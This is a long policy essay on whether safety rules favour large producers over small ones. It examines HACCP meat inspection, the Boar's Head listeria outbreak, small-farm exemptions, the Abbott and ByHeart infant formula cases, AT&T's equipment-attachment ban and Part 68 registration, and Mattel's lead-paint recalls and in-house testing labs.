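Before 1906, the big Chicago packers complained that dealers were sending condemned animals to small plants with no inspector. Large producers still make similar complaints, which are partly justified because large producers can more easily afford fixed compliance costs, such as a laboratory, and have more valuable reputations to protect. But one dirty machine in a large plant can make people ill in twenty states. Recent evidence from American meat, vegetables and infant formula does not fully support the large producers' case, nor does it show that small producers are safe.

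### A hazard plan for every meat plant

The inspectors who entered plants after the 1906 Act relied mainly on sight, touch and smell, which could reveal a tubercular cow but not bacteria. In 1993 undercooked hamburgers from Jack in the Box restaurants infected people with a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. About 700 people in four states fell ill, 170 went to hospital and four died, according to Meat+Poultry's *Food safety milestone*. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects meat for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), responded with a rule, *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996).

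Under HACCP, each plant works out where its own product could become dangerous and keeps watch at those points. In a plant that cooks hams, the steps might look like this:

1. List the hazards. Bacteria in the raw ham could survive cooking.
2. Find the critical control points, where the plant can prevent the hazard. Here, that is the oven.
3. Set a critical limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature at the centre of the ham.
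4. Monitor it. A worker takes the temperature of hams from every batch.
5. If a batch falls short, cook it again or destroy it, and find out what went wrong with the oven.
6. Verify that the system works, for instance by testing the thermometers.
7. Keep records of all this for the inspector.

A plan like this depends heavily on the firm's honesty and competence, since the firm chooses the control points and writes the records. The rule therefore added two checks on the meat itself. Slaughter plants had to test carcasses for ordinary *E. coli*, a sign of faecal contamination. They also had to meet a standard for salmonella, for which FSIS did the testing.

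Small plants objected that they lacked the time and training for HACCP and could not afford the daily testing, antimicrobial treatments and cooling requirements in the original proposal. FSIS revised those requirements and created a category for very small businesses, those with fewer than 10 employees or less than $2.5 million in annual sales. All plants eventually had to comply. Those with more than 500 employees had 18 months, small plants had 30 and very small ones had 42, according to FSIS.

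### What the rule cost, and who closed

Forecasts of HACCP's cost ranged from less than 1 cent per pound to about 17 cents per pound of beef. After the rule took effect, a survey by USDA's economists put the actual cost at about a third of a cent per pound, well above FSIS's prediction. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments* explains that FSIS had left out the extra workers and most of the new equipment that plants needed.

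The survey's average is weighted by pounds of meat, and giant plants produce most of the pounds, so it barely reflects small plants' costs. Suppose one large plant produces 99 million pounds at a compliance cost of 0.3 cents a pound, while nine small plants produce a total of 1 million pounds at 3 cents. Compliance adds about a third of a cent to the cost of the average pound, but the average plant pays 2.7 cents a pound. The USDA Economic Research Service did find that small plants, which tend to make more specialised products, had much higher average costs than giant ones. One of the survey's tables lists cattle plants' variable costs alone as about 2 cents a pound, presumably because it counts every plant equally.

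Plant size matters more for equipment and testing than for cleaning. A steam pasteurizer or similar machine may cost over $1 million, which only the largest plants can justify, while cleaning by hand costs about the same per animal in a plant of any size. In cattle slaughter, the USDA Economic Research Service found that large plants used more safety equipment and did more testing, but that small plants were nearly as sophisticated in their sanitation and daily operations. Ollinger (2003), in *Managing for Safer Food*, also found that sanitation took up about the same share of costs in large and small plants.

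Some small plants did close. Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007), in *Did the pathogen reduction and hazard analysis and critical control points regulation ...*, compared plants' chances of closing before, during and after the rule's introduction, and found that small and very small slaughter plants were more likely to close during it than before. But very small plants also opened at a faster rate in those years, probably because the economy was strong. Not every closure is a loss to the public. Ollinger found that plants with poor sanitation and process controls were more likely to go out of business, and a safety rule should cause some of these plants to close.

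It is harder to say how much cleaner the rule made the meat. The head of FSIS said in Food Safety News' *25 years later FSIS final rule on pathogen reduction* (2021) that HACCP had "marked a dramatic change", but FSIS wrote the rule, so it is not a neutral judge. Some meat buyers also set their own safety requirements, so even a clear fall in contamination would not be entirely due to the government.

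There is better evidence on whether small plants produce dirtier meat. Britain's Food Standards Agency examined small slaughterhouses that the law exempts from routine testing. On two general measures of hygiene, their carcasses were no more contaminated than those from slaughterhouses that do test. The agency estimated that red meat from the exempt slaughterhouses caused at most 151 of the 8,533 salmonella cases reported in England and Wales in 2022. That number is low partly because they produce little meat, but the amount they produce doesn't affect the carcass comparison. The carcass results suggest that a small slaughterhouse can be as clean as a large one without routine testing.

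### Boar's Head

Boar's Head, a well-known American brand of sliced meats, had the size and money to run a clean plant. But in 2024, liverwurst from its factory in Jarratt, Virginia, caused an outbreak of listeriosis, an infection most dangerous to old people, newborns and pregnant women. FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) reports that 61 people in 19 states fell ill, with a median age of 78. Of these, 60 went to hospital and 10 died.

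Listeria is a particular problem in cold meats because it grows at refrigerator temperatures and people eat the meat without cooking it again. Under federal rules, a plant can treat the meat after cooking to kill any new bacteria and also add something that slows their growth, do only one of these, or rely on keeping the factory clean. The Jarratt plant relied on cleanliness alone.

Inspectors at the Boar's Head plant found meat and fat left on equipment from the previous day, cracked floors that could hold moisture, and condensation dripping onto exposed meat. In one case a fan was blowing condensation onto the products. Other records described live and dead insects and black and green mould, according to Audacy's *'Inadequate sanitation practices' at Boar's Head contributed to deadly listeria outbreak*. Inspectors recorded 69 violations in the year to 2 August 2024. Meat+Poultry's *CDC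 issues final update on Boar's Head Listeria outbreak* reports that one USDA note had described the plant as an "imminent threat" before anyone fell ill.

So the government knew about the dirt, and the plant had to correct each violation as it came up, but nobody treated dozens of violations as a sign that the whole system had failed. FSIS has since told inspectors to look for such patterns and to check for listeria risks each week at every plant that makes ready-to-eat meat. The Jarratt inspectors worked for the state of Virginia under an agreement with FSIS. The law required inspection, but as in 1906, Congress decided how much of it to pay for. Federal funding for agreements like Virginia's has not risen since 2020, so the states have had to absorb the extra cost.

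Testing came late and was not very sensitive. The decisive sample was an unopened package of liverwurst that Maryland officials had bought in a shop. Only one of the 81 samples FSIS took in the factory tested positive, and it came from a pallet jack that workers wheeled between the raw and the cooked meat. Boar's Head eventually recalled more than 7 million pounds of meat and closed the plant indefinitely. A smaller producer with the same practices would probably have hurt fewer people because it would have had fewer customers.

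### The farms Congress left out

Congress treated small producers of fruit and vegetables more generously. The Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law in January 2011, required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to write safety rules for farms. Senators Jon Tester of Montana and Kay Hagan of North Carolina secured an exemption in the bill for small farms that sell directly or locally.

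According to FDA, a farm must meet two conditions to qualify for the Tester-Hagan exemption. Its food sales must have averaged less than $500,000 a year over the previous three years. More than half of those sales, by value, must also have gone to consumers, or to restaurants and shops in the same state, on the same Indian reservation, or within 275 miles. The dollar limit rises with inflation and averaged $686,476 for 2023 to 2025, according to FDA's *FSMA Inflation Adjusted Cut Offs*.

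An exempt farm does not have to write a detailed safety plan or keep extensive records, but it must give its name and address on the label or where it sells the food, and FDA can withdraw the exemption during an outbreak, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Title 21, §350h*. Press reports at the time often left out these conditions. In Grist's *The real nitty gritty on small farms and food safety bill* (2010), the reporter David Gumpert admitted that he and almost everyone else covering the amendment had not read all of it before the vote.

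Large growers were unhappy with the bill's exemption for small farms. Bottemiller (2010), in *United Fresh*, reported that their trade association found the bill's success "bittersweet". Opponents of the exemption argued that bacteria can contaminate lettuce on a farm of any size, so every farm should take basic precautions. Large growers stood to gain if their small competitors had to pay for the same paperwork. But the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that doesn't sell produce, also opposed the exemption, as Food Safety News' *Nearly 80 percent of produce growers to be exempt* notes. Another consumer group, Food & Water Watch, supported it.

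Tester replied that a small farm should not face the same expensive rules as a big factory supplying the whole country, and that "dangerous foodborne outbreaks don't start with family agriculture" (quoted in Food Quality & Safety). His point about expense is fair, but Food Safety News' *Powerful coalition gains exemption for small farmers* says that no scientific evidence supports his claim about outbreaks.

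The claim is also hard to test. Investigators often discover an outbreak when people in several places fall ill with the same strain. If a market stall poisons six people one weekend, most of them may never see a doctor, and nobody may connect the cases. So small farms look safer partly because their outbreaks are harder to detect. Large farms would also cause the largest outbreaks even if every serving were equally safe, because they feed more people. Comparing the risks requires counting illnesses per serving by farm size, which ordinary outbreak reports do not do.

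The exemption covers many farms that together produce little food. When FDA proposed its produce rule in 2013, it expected the rule to apply in full to 40,496 farms. Another 75,716 fell under the Tester-Hagan exemption, and 34,433 had sales of less than $25,000, so 73 percent of produce farms were wholly or partly exempt. Food businesses of all kinds with sales under $500,000 produced less than 1 percent of American food by value, according to Food Quality & Safety. If a dollar's worth of their food were five times as likely to make someone ill as a dollar's worth from larger businesses, they would still cause only about 5 percent of the illness.

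That is a good argument for keeping the rules for small farms cheap, though contaminated spinach from a small farm can still make people ill. The sales limit makes sense because it spares the farms that could least afford the fixed costs. The distance limit is harder to defend on safety grounds, since spinach is no more dangerous when it is sold more than 275 miles away, although customers may find it easier to trace food back to a nearby farm. The meat rule dealt with the same problem by giving small plants more time and dropping some expensive requirements, which left their customers better protected.

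### Abbott and the formula shortage

Small producers have little of the American infant formula market. The four largest companies have 97 percent of sales, including Mead Johnson with 39 percent and Abbott with 27 percent, according to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) figures in Food Politics' *The FTC's wishy-washy report on infant formula disruptions*.

Safety rules are only part of the reason a few companies dominate the infant formula market. More than half of all formula goes to families in WIC, a federal nutrition programme for mothers and young children. Each state generally gives one manufacturer the contract for its WIC families in exchange for a rebate. Small companies cannot match the rebates that large ones offer. From 2003 to 2013, only the three largest manufacturers bid for these contracts, according to FTC findings quoted by the Cato Institute. The winner also tends to dominate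 the rest of the state's market.

In September 2021 a former employee of Abbott's plant in Sturgis, Michigan, made allegations to the FDA that included falsifying records, releasing untested formula, hiding information during a 2019 audit and retaliating against workers who raised concerns (National Academies, *2022 Infant Formula Shortage and Response*, 2024). Abbott did not recall the formula until 17 February 2022, after the FDA had investigated and recommended a recall. Abbott then stopped production at the plant.

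By then investigators knew of infants who had fallen ill with *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that is often deadly to newborns, after drinking formula from Sturgis. The final count was four infants in three states. The infection may have contributed to two deaths, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Cronobacter Outbreak Linked to Powdered Infant Formula*.

Nobody proved that the formula was responsible. FDA found four strains of *Cronobacter* in the plant and Abbott found a fifth, but none matched the two samples available from patients (Food Safety News, *Five strains of bacteria found at infant formula plant*). FDA's tests of the formula were negative. Abbott (2022) stressed that CDC had ended its investigation without finding a link.

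That is accurate, but it does not clear the plant. Investigators had no samples from the other two infants to compare, and the National Academies point out that *Cronobacter* spreads unevenly through powder, so a test can miss it in a contaminated batch. Whatever made these four infants ill, the plant made food for newborns and had five strains of a potentially deadly bacterium in it. In May the Justice Department (2022) filed a complaint against Abbott and a proposed settlement that allowed the plant to reopen if Abbott took specific safety measures. Production restarted, but a storm then flooded the plant and closed it again.

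The closure led to a national shortage. The pandemic had already disrupted supplies, and parents understandably stockpiled formula, which made the shortage worse. In a survey of 178 families who used formula during the shortage, a fifth had at least four weeks' supply at home. Families also bought several brands when a new one upset the baby's stomach, which left them with open cans they could not use.

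The shortage also spread to states that did not buy from Abbott. After the recall, Abbott paid rebates to its contract states even when WIC families there bought other brands. Its competitors could therefore sell to those families at the full wholesale price, but had to pay rebates in their own contract states. This gave them a financial reason to send formula to Abbott's states, and shortages appeared in the states where they held the contracts.

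The government had to suspend many of its own rules to get formula to families. USDA let WIC families use other brands and can sizes, and FDA allowed imports it would normally have kept out. USDA could issue its waivers nationwide only because emergency declarations for COVID-19 were still in force. The National Academies found that without those declarations, USDA would have had no power to issue the waivers in response to a recall.

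FERN's *FTC* quotes the FTC's conclusion that "concentrated production can also concentrate risk". When production is concentrated, closing a dirty plant can leave babies without food, and the company knows that this gives safety inspectors a humane reason to keep it open.

### ByHeart and its milk powder

ByHeart began making infant formula in March 2022, during the shortage, when the market seemed to need new producers. By 2025 it had about 1 percent of American sales. That autumn its formula caused the first documented outbreak of botulism from infant formula in the United States. FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025) records 48 infants ill in 17 states, with 28 confirmed cases and 20 probable ones. All 48 went to hospital, and none died.

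ByHeart's formula was linked to illness much more strongly than Abbott's had been. From 1 August to 10 November 2025, doctors across the country treated 84 infants for botulism. Of these, 36 had drunk powdered formula, and 15 of the 36 had drunk ByHeart. That is more than 40 percent, although the brand had only 1 percent of the market. Laboratories then found the bacterium in unopened cans, and bacteria from one can matched a sample from a sick infant. ByHeart recalled two lots on 8 November and the rest of its formula three days later. Parents could buy other brands, so no shortage followed. Some shops kept selling the recalled cans for weeks.

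FDA had already warned ByHeart in August 2023 about significant violations of the formula rules (FDA 2023). The company's plant in Reading, Pennsylvania, stopped production that September. When inspectors returned to the plant that winter, they cited six more failings, including pests and unclean surfaces, according to FDA's *Establishment Inspection Report*.

The plant in Allerton, Iowa, which made the powder base for ByHeart's formula, passed an inspection without criticism in January 2024. A year later, FDA's *Establishment Inspection Report* listed three violations. The plant had released an ingredient that it had not stored safely, had not cleared places where rodents could live, and had not adequately monitored the floor around its dryer after finding *Cronobacter* there. FDA left the company to correct these problems voluntarily, as its ratings allow when inspectors find faults but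 see no need for official action.

None of these failings explains the botulism. Inspectors traced the bacterium to organic whole milk powder that ByHeart had bought. Marler Blog (2026), by a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, quotes FDA's finding that raw materials were "more likely the source of the outbreak" than ByHeart's equipment or storage. The lawyer argues that ByHeart was still to blame, because FDA had named botulism as a known hazard in formula in March 2023 and formula makers are responsible for controlling their ingredients. The lawyer has an interest in blaming ByHeart, but the argument is reasonable. ByHeart could have tested every dairy ingredient and every finished batch for the bacterium earlier, but promised to do so only in June 2026.

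Two outbreaks are too few to show that small formula makers are more dangerous than large ones. ByHeart's formula made far more infants ill than investigators linked to Abbott's Sturgis plant, though ByHeart had a small fraction of Abbott's sales. But the contaminated ingredient came from an outside supplier, and a large company might have bought it too. The two cases are better evidence about how a company's size affects supply, because parents switched brands after ByHeart's failure, but parents across the country had to search for formula after Abbott's.

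In the summer of 2026, four more infants developed botulism after drinking formula from another brand, Nara Organics. Organic West Milk had supplied the milk for both Nara's and ByHeart's formula, and Dairy Farmers of America had dried it. A sample from one of these infants matched samples from a sick infant in the earlier outbreak and from unopened cans of ByHeart, according to FDA's *Post-Outbreak Response Activities*. FDA believes the two outbreaks share a source but has not worked out where the milk became contaminated.

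Several brands can depend on one dryer, so a market with more brands may be less varied than it looks. Testing powder at the dryer would protect the customers of every brand that buys it, and small companies could share the cost. But the spores survive ordinary pasteurization, few laboratories can test for them, results can take more than two weeks, and a negative result does not prove that the powder is safe.

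## The telephone monopoly and other makers' equipment

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) itself wrote the rule on what Americans could attach to their telephones, whereas governments wrote the food rules, even where companies had shaped them. AT&T ran the long-distance network, and its subsidiaries provided local service in areas with more than 80 percent of the country's telephones. Regulators considered this service monopoly lawful. AT&T also had a monopoly of telephone sets and office switchboards, which it kept after Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired by forbidding customers to attach other makers' equipment, according to *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), an antitrust ruling by the Second Circuit appeals court.

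The ban was a clause in AT&T's tariff, the list of prices and conditions that it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). It covered anything "not furnished by the telephone company", so AT&T had in effect given itself the exclusive right to supply equipment. AT&T could cut off customers who broke the ban.

AT&T argued that "foreign attachments" could put dangerous voltages on the wires and injure its workers. It said the attachments could also let noise and other people's conversations into calls, or cause wrong numbers, false busy signals and incorrect bills. Even if a customer was willing to tolerate a bad telephone, AT&T argued, the neighbours would suffer too. The company added that it was responsible for the whole system and so had to control every part of it.

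### A cup over the mouthpiece

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its makers had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. AT&T told sellers and customers that the tariff prohibited it, and some distributors stopped selling it. In December 1948 the Hush-A-Phone Corporation complained to the commission.

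The commission ruled for AT&T in December 1955, more than four years after hearing the final arguments. It found that the cup did no physical harm to the telephone system, and it dismissed as "largely conjectural" AT&T's claim that such a clumsy device would leave more telephones off the hook. But a user who pressed the cup to the face for full privacy sounded less clear and up to 13 decibels quieter. The commission called this a public detriment and decided it outweighed the benefit of privacy.

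In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the commission's ruling. The judges pointed out that the muffled voice affected only the two people on the call. AT&T did not object to customers cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which muffled the voice at least as much. The court held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". In a footnote, the judges also called the procedure unfair, because AT&T could sell a device until the commission stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for permission to sell one.

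In *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, Tran (2019) calls 1956 an important turning point, but AT&T conceded very little at first. The commission ordered the company to allow the Hush-A-Phone and any other harmless device. AT&T's new tariff let customers use devices for their own convenience, but still banned direct electrical connections and anything that linked the telephone network to another communications system. The commission let this tariff take effect in 1957.

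### The Carterfone

Two years later a Texas inventor, Thomas Carter, began selling a device that linked telephone calls to two-way radios. An operator at the radio's base station put the telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle. When the person on the telephone spoke, a circuit switched on the radio transmitter, and when the person stopped, the radio went back to receiving. No wire joined the two systems. Carter sold about 3,500 Carterfones by the end of 1966, although AT&T warned customers that they could lose their telephone service for using one.

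Carter sued AT&T under antitrust law, and the court sent the tariff question to the FCC. A hearing examiner found the Carterfone harmless but wanted to keep the general ban, fearing that other devices might seriously harm the network. But the FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) struck down the whole ban because it covered "harmless as well as harmful devices". Customers could connect a device as long as it did not adversely affect the company's operations or the system's usefulness to others. AT&T could still block devices that caused actual harm, and it could set reasonable technical standards.

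AT&T had warned that outside suppliers would resist network improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC answered that AT&T could revise its standards whenever the network changed, and that owners would then have to rebuild their devices or stop using them. Customers who chose to buy their own equipment would therefore bear the cost when it became obsolete.

### AT&T's protective unit

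AT&T later told the Second Circuit that its review group had thought technical standards feasible. But the group feared antitrust trouble if AT&T enforced standards against its competitors, and it worried that careless installation could make even good equipment dangerous. From January 1969, AT&T therefore let customers wire other makers' equipment to the network only through a "protective connecting arrangement", a device that AT&T supplied, installed and maintained at the customer's expense. AT&T also insisted on supplying the part that dialled, which in practice meant the ordinary telephone.

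The new tariff also limited the strength and frequency of the signals that customers' equipment could send. With these limits AT&T had written much of a technical standard, but it also required customers to use its own unit.

In *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), the FCC let the tariff take effect without approving it. It reasoned that the Carterfone decision let customers add devices to the telephone system but not replace parts of it. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson, who had written that decision, dissented. He compared AT&T to an electric company that insisted on making, installing and repairing every toaster.

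The requirement raised rivals' costs directly, since customers who rented from AT&T did not need the unit. Litton, a competitor that later sued, said the unit alone cost more than renting a telephone from AT&T, so nobody else could sell ordinary telephones. It also said the cost shut competitors out of office systems with up to five lines, which made up over 90 percent of one of the two main types.

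Two Atlanta hotels had the same brand of switchboard. One leased its switchboard from AT&T, which had bought it from the manufacturer, and didn't need a protective unit. The other bought directly from the manufacturer and was required to have a protective unit. AT&T could say that its own staff maintained the first switchboard, but that was a reason for checking the other hotel's maintenance rather than for requiring a protective unit.

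### Which harms were real

The commission asked the National Academy of Sciences for a technical opinion. The academy's panel of fifteen included a vice president of Bell Laboratories and an assistant vice president of AT&T, along with people from Xerox, Univac and other organisations. In its report, *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), the panel agreed with AT&T that connecting equipment without any controls would be harmful.

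The National Academy of Sciences' *Transmission and Protection Considerations*, a section of the report, explains how the harm could arise. Long-distance systems carried many calls through the same amplifiers, so one customer's strong signal could add noise to other people's calls or, at worst, cut them off. The panel traced AT&T's power limit back to the design of these systems:

1. Engineers had designed the systems for a long-term average of 16 decibels below one milliwatt on each channel.
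2. The two people on a call seldom talk at once, and some channels are idle, so a signal in use could average 13 decibels below one milliwatt.
3. A signal usually lost one more decibel between the local exchange and the point where engineers measured it, so the limit at the exchange was 12 decibels below one milliwatt, or about 0.06 milliwatts, averaged over any three seconds.

People talking on the telephone had no reason to exceed this limit on signal strength, but people sending computer data did, because a stronger signal reduced their own errors while making other customers' service worse. The network had no filters or limiters to stop them. A signal concentrated around 2,600 hertz could also interfere with the tones that controlled long-distance calls, disconnecting a call or disrupting the billing.

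The danger to workers was also real, because they handled fine wires with bare hands, in cables that could contain 2,700 pairs. The existing safety devices usually did not respond to 110 volts, the ordinary household supply, so a badly wired machine in an office could kill a worker repairing the line. Poorly designed equipment could also upset the electrical balance between a line's two wires, so that callers on neighbouring lines heard one another. That fault was hard to trace because the customer responsible might notice nothing wrong.

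The panel also found that engineers could describe these harms, and the limits needed to prevent them, clearly enough for people of ordinary technical competence to follow. It considered two remedies adequate, separately or together: AT&T's protective unit, and an officially authorised set of standards with enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance. The panel saw no technical reason why either would significantly hold back innovation, and it left the choice to others because the remaining questions were economic and social. AT&T later told the Second Circuit that the report had on balance favoured the protective unit, but the letter presenting the panel's findings states no such preference.

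### The search for actual damage

An internal AT&T report of about 1971 admitted that telephone companies found it "virtually impossible to cite cases of harm" from competitors' equipment, although some customers had been connecting their own equipment for years. Another internal report, in 1972, recommended dropping the protective unit.

The following year AT&T reported to the commission that private lines between cities produced at least 50 percent more trouble reports when they had customers' own equipment on them, and ordinary telephone lines over 25 percent more. These figures do not show what caused the trouble, and AT&T officials later conceded that the studies did not "prove anything". A more persuasive figure is that 8.5 percent of the private-line customers who used their own data transmitters were exceeding the power limits, as one would expect from the panel's reasoning. But that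 shows a need to check the equipment, which certification would do.

AT&T's chairman, John deButts, publicly opposed certification in September 1973, calling the network "too valuable a resource to risk". Litton left the market early in 1974 and then sued. A jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith and awarded Litton about $92 million, which antitrust law tripled. The Second Circuit upheld the verdict in 1983.

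AT&T had a reasonable defence. It said Litton had failed because of weak products, poor management and bribery by some of its own officials, and pointed out that several state regulators had also supported the protective unit. The jury may have been wrong about AT&T's motives. But even if deButts was sincere, the panel had found three years earlier that certification could protect the network.

### Registration

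California's regulator concluded in April 1975 that certification would protect the network from some kinds of equipment, and it kept the protective unit as an option (California Public Utilities Commission, 1975). Late that year the federal commission adopted a national registration programme, known as Part 68 after its place in the commission's rules. The procedures ran to 112 pages, according to the online History of Computer Communications.

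The programme set published limits on the main hazards: dangerous voltages, excessive signal power, unbalanced lines and faulty control signals. A manufacturer tested a model against these limits, in its own laboratory or a hired one, and applied to the commission to register it. Customers could then plug any telephone of that model straight into a standard socket. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network* (1999) also has rules for equipment that turns out to cause harm and for revoking a registration.

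Testing and paperwork added a fixed cost for each model, but a manufacturer could avoid it by selling equipment for use with AT&T's protective unit, as before. The commission also simplified the procedure after telephone companies complained, and the companies estimated that this change saved $250 million, according to the Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977).

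Telephone companies had to register their own equipment too, although the programme grandfathered almost everything they already had. Judge Widener, who dissented in the Fourth Circuit case, saw no safety reason to include them, since their telephones had been on the network for about a century. AT&T estimated its first-year costs at $94 million, and Widener expected customers to end up paying. His complaint about the expense was fair, but a faulty AT&T telephone could electrocute a line worker as easily as a competitor's could. A company that has to meet the same limits as its rivals also has less reason to press for unnecessarily strict ones.

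Court challenges delayed the programme until October 1977. The commission had added office switchboards in 1976, but only those with built-in protective circuits, and it did not drop that condition until April 1978. That was almost thirty years after Hush-A-Phone's complaint, and for most of that time AT&T had kept its market while others argued about the danger.

### What happened to the network and its customers

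As late as 1983, the Second Circuit noted that nobody had proved, to the FCC or in the Litton case, that competitors' equipment had harmed the network. Crosstalk is hard to trace, so this is weaker evidence than a count of faults before and after registration would be. But the FCC later loosened its own control, which it probably would not have done if it had faced widespread damage. Under its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001), it stopped approving equipment, handed the technical limits to an industry council, and let manufacturers either go to a private certification body or declare compliance themselves.

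The original ban limited customers' choice of modems, which turn computer data into tones that a telephone line can carry. AT&T had allowed competitors' modems on lines that customers leased, but not on the public telephone network. When the protective unit replaced the ban in 1969, Vadic, UDS and dozens of other start-ups saw an opening, according to History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I*. So competition in modems began before registration, which later allowed other companies' modems, answering machines and ordinary telephones to connect without AT&T's unit.

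Buyers of registered equipment no longer had to pay for the protective unit. State regulators were more worried about household telephone bills, which they had kept low by letting telephone companies overcharge for office equipment and extension telephones. Their national association estimated that competition would cost consumers between $360 million and $740 million a year by 1980. The Fourth Circuit replied that states could find the subsidy elsewhere, for instance by charging businesses more for their lines. It is hard to tell who was right, because the break-up of AT&T in 1984 also changed telephone charges. The states were concerned with who should pay for telephone service, not with the safety of the network.

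### An open standard or an exclusive supplier

AT&T was right that the network needed protection, but it banned devices according to who supplied them. Published limits on the device itself can keep out a dangerous product without keeping out a competitor. So when a firm says a technology is too dangerous for others to supply, it is worth asking whether anyone could write down what makes the firm's own version safe.

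Telephones were an unusually easy case. Engineers understood how the harm would arise, and they could measure voltage and signal power where a device met the line. Most of the harm stopped when somebody unplugged the device. An electric shock could not be undone, so waiting for proof of actual harm, as a loose reading of the Carterfone decision might suggest, would have been foolish for that hazard. Registration dealt with it by requiring tests before anyone connected the equipment. An open standard can therefore work even when the harm is permanent, provided a test can reveal the danger in advance.

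Some dangers, like botulism spores in milk powder, are much harder to test for. If nobody can write an adequate standard and one failure could do enormous, permanent damage, a government may have good reason to allow very few suppliers, or none. But that is a weak argument for trusting the incumbent, because without an adequate test nobody can show that its product is safe either.

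## Toy testing after Mattel's lead paint recalls

Lead is much easier to detect than botulism spores. By 2011 a laboratory could measure the lead in a toy's paint for under $20. So after the American toy recalls of 2007, people argued mainly about who should do the testing and who could afford it.

Between August and October 2007, Mattel, the largest American toymaker, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price recalled about 95 toy models whose paint exceeded the 1978 limit of 0.06 percent lead. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates toys, describes the recalls in *Mattel, Fisher-Price to Pay $2.3 Million Civil Penalty* (2009). The two companies had imported about 2 million of these toys, according to the settlement published in the Federal Register as *Mattel, Inc. and Fisher-Price, Inc., Provisional Acceptance of a Settlement Agreement* (2009). They included 967,000 toys based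 on Sesame Street, Dora the Explorer and other characters, and 633,000 Barbie accessories. Nearly 500,000 of the 2 million had not yet gone out to shops.

Mattel's recall of 14 August covered 19 million products worldwide, but many of those had small magnets rather than lead paint (Claims Journal 2007). Several dozen companies recalled toys that year, and RC2, which sold Thomas & Friends wooden trains, later agreed to pay a $1.25 million penalty (CPSC's *RC2 Corp. to Pay $1.25 Million Civil Penalty* (2009)).

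Mattel and Fisher-Price had no reports of injuries from the lead when they announced the recalls. That is only slightly reassuring, because lead can damage a child's brain permanently and few parents would trace such damage to a toy.

Mattel already had a rule against uncertified paint, but some suppliers broke it. One contractor, Apex, gave certified paint to a subcontractor, Boyi, which used uncertified paint on Fisher-Price locomotives instead. Two subcontractors of another company did the same with Barbie's pets and furniture, according to Times Higher Education's *Mattel Recalls 800,000 Lead-Tainted Toys*. Some trusted suppliers had switched to cheaper paint that was not on Mattel's approved list. A Mattel executive denied that the company had pressed them to save money (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Mattel shifts into crisis mode after quality problems*).

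Mattel's chief executive, Robert Eckert, admitted to the Senate that the company had not watched its subcontractors closely enough. In June 2009 Mattel agreed to pay $2.3 million for itself and Fisher-Price, a little over a dollar for each toy imported. Both companies denied knowingly breaking the law.

### The 2008 Act and its exception

The commission had shrunk too much to test the nation's toys itself, and Consumer Reports was asking Congress to restore the staff of more than 700 it had in 1974. The toy industry's association backed compulsory testing in September 2007, when its members, like the meat packers in 1906, badly needed to regain customers' trust. Consumer advocates wanted more. Claybrook (2007), in *House Committee Should Put Children First, Pass Tougher Toy Regulations*, complained that industry lobbyists had weakened the House bill and that its testing requirements were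 far too limited.

The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which became law in August 2008, tightened the limit on lead in paint. It also limited lead in the other parts of children's products, now to 100 parts per million, and restricted phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. Before selling a children's product, a manufacturer had to send samples to an accredited outside laboratory and certify the product based on the results.

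The Act also let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if the commission accredited it as "firewalled", meaning protected from pressure by the company that owned it. Under the U.S. Code's *Product certification and labeling*, the commission had to find that:

1. Accrediting the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as using an independent one.
2. The laboratory had procedures to protect its results from undue influence by the manufacturer or anyone else with an interest in them.
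3. It would tell the commission immediately if anyone tried to hide or influence a result.
4. Its staff could report such attempts to the commission confidentially.

Mattel pushed hard for this exception and spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2008, according to Claims Journal (2009). Reason's *Plastic Politics* says all of that money went toward the laboratory clause, but the federal records that Claims Journal cites list it as the company's lobbying in general.

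### Mattel's seven laboratories

Less than seven weeks after the commission announced Mattel's penalty, its staff recommended that the commissioners accredit seven Mattel laboratories (Ewell, 2009, *Accreditation of Seven Laboratories As "Firewalled" Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies*). Two were in Mexico, two in China, and one each in Malaysia, Indonesia and California. All seven would test for lead paint, and four would also check for small parts that a child could choke on.

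Four senior officials had reviewed the applications, including training materials, attendance records, laboratory manuals, organisational charts and accreditation certificates, and voted unanimously in favour. They turned down two requests to run further tests, explaining that the accreditation papers for those tests did not properly cite the commission's rule. Each laboratory also had to meet the international standard that applied to outside laboratories and be re-examined at least every two years.

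The officials' list was a reasonable way to check whether Mattel had the right procedures, but it would not have shown whether the company's laboratories caught lead as reliably as independent ones, which was the law's first requirement. The commissioners approved the laboratories 3–0 and issued no press release.

Mattel argued that its laboratories were as good as any. A spokeswoman said it had "extremely qualified people who work feet away from our production lines" and tested more than any other toy company. Mattel also sent some products to outside laboratories. Michael Green of the Center for Environmental Health in California found it ironic that a principal source of the problem got favourable treatment while smaller companies had to pay outsiders. Don Mays of Consumers Union compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse (San Mateo Daily Journal).

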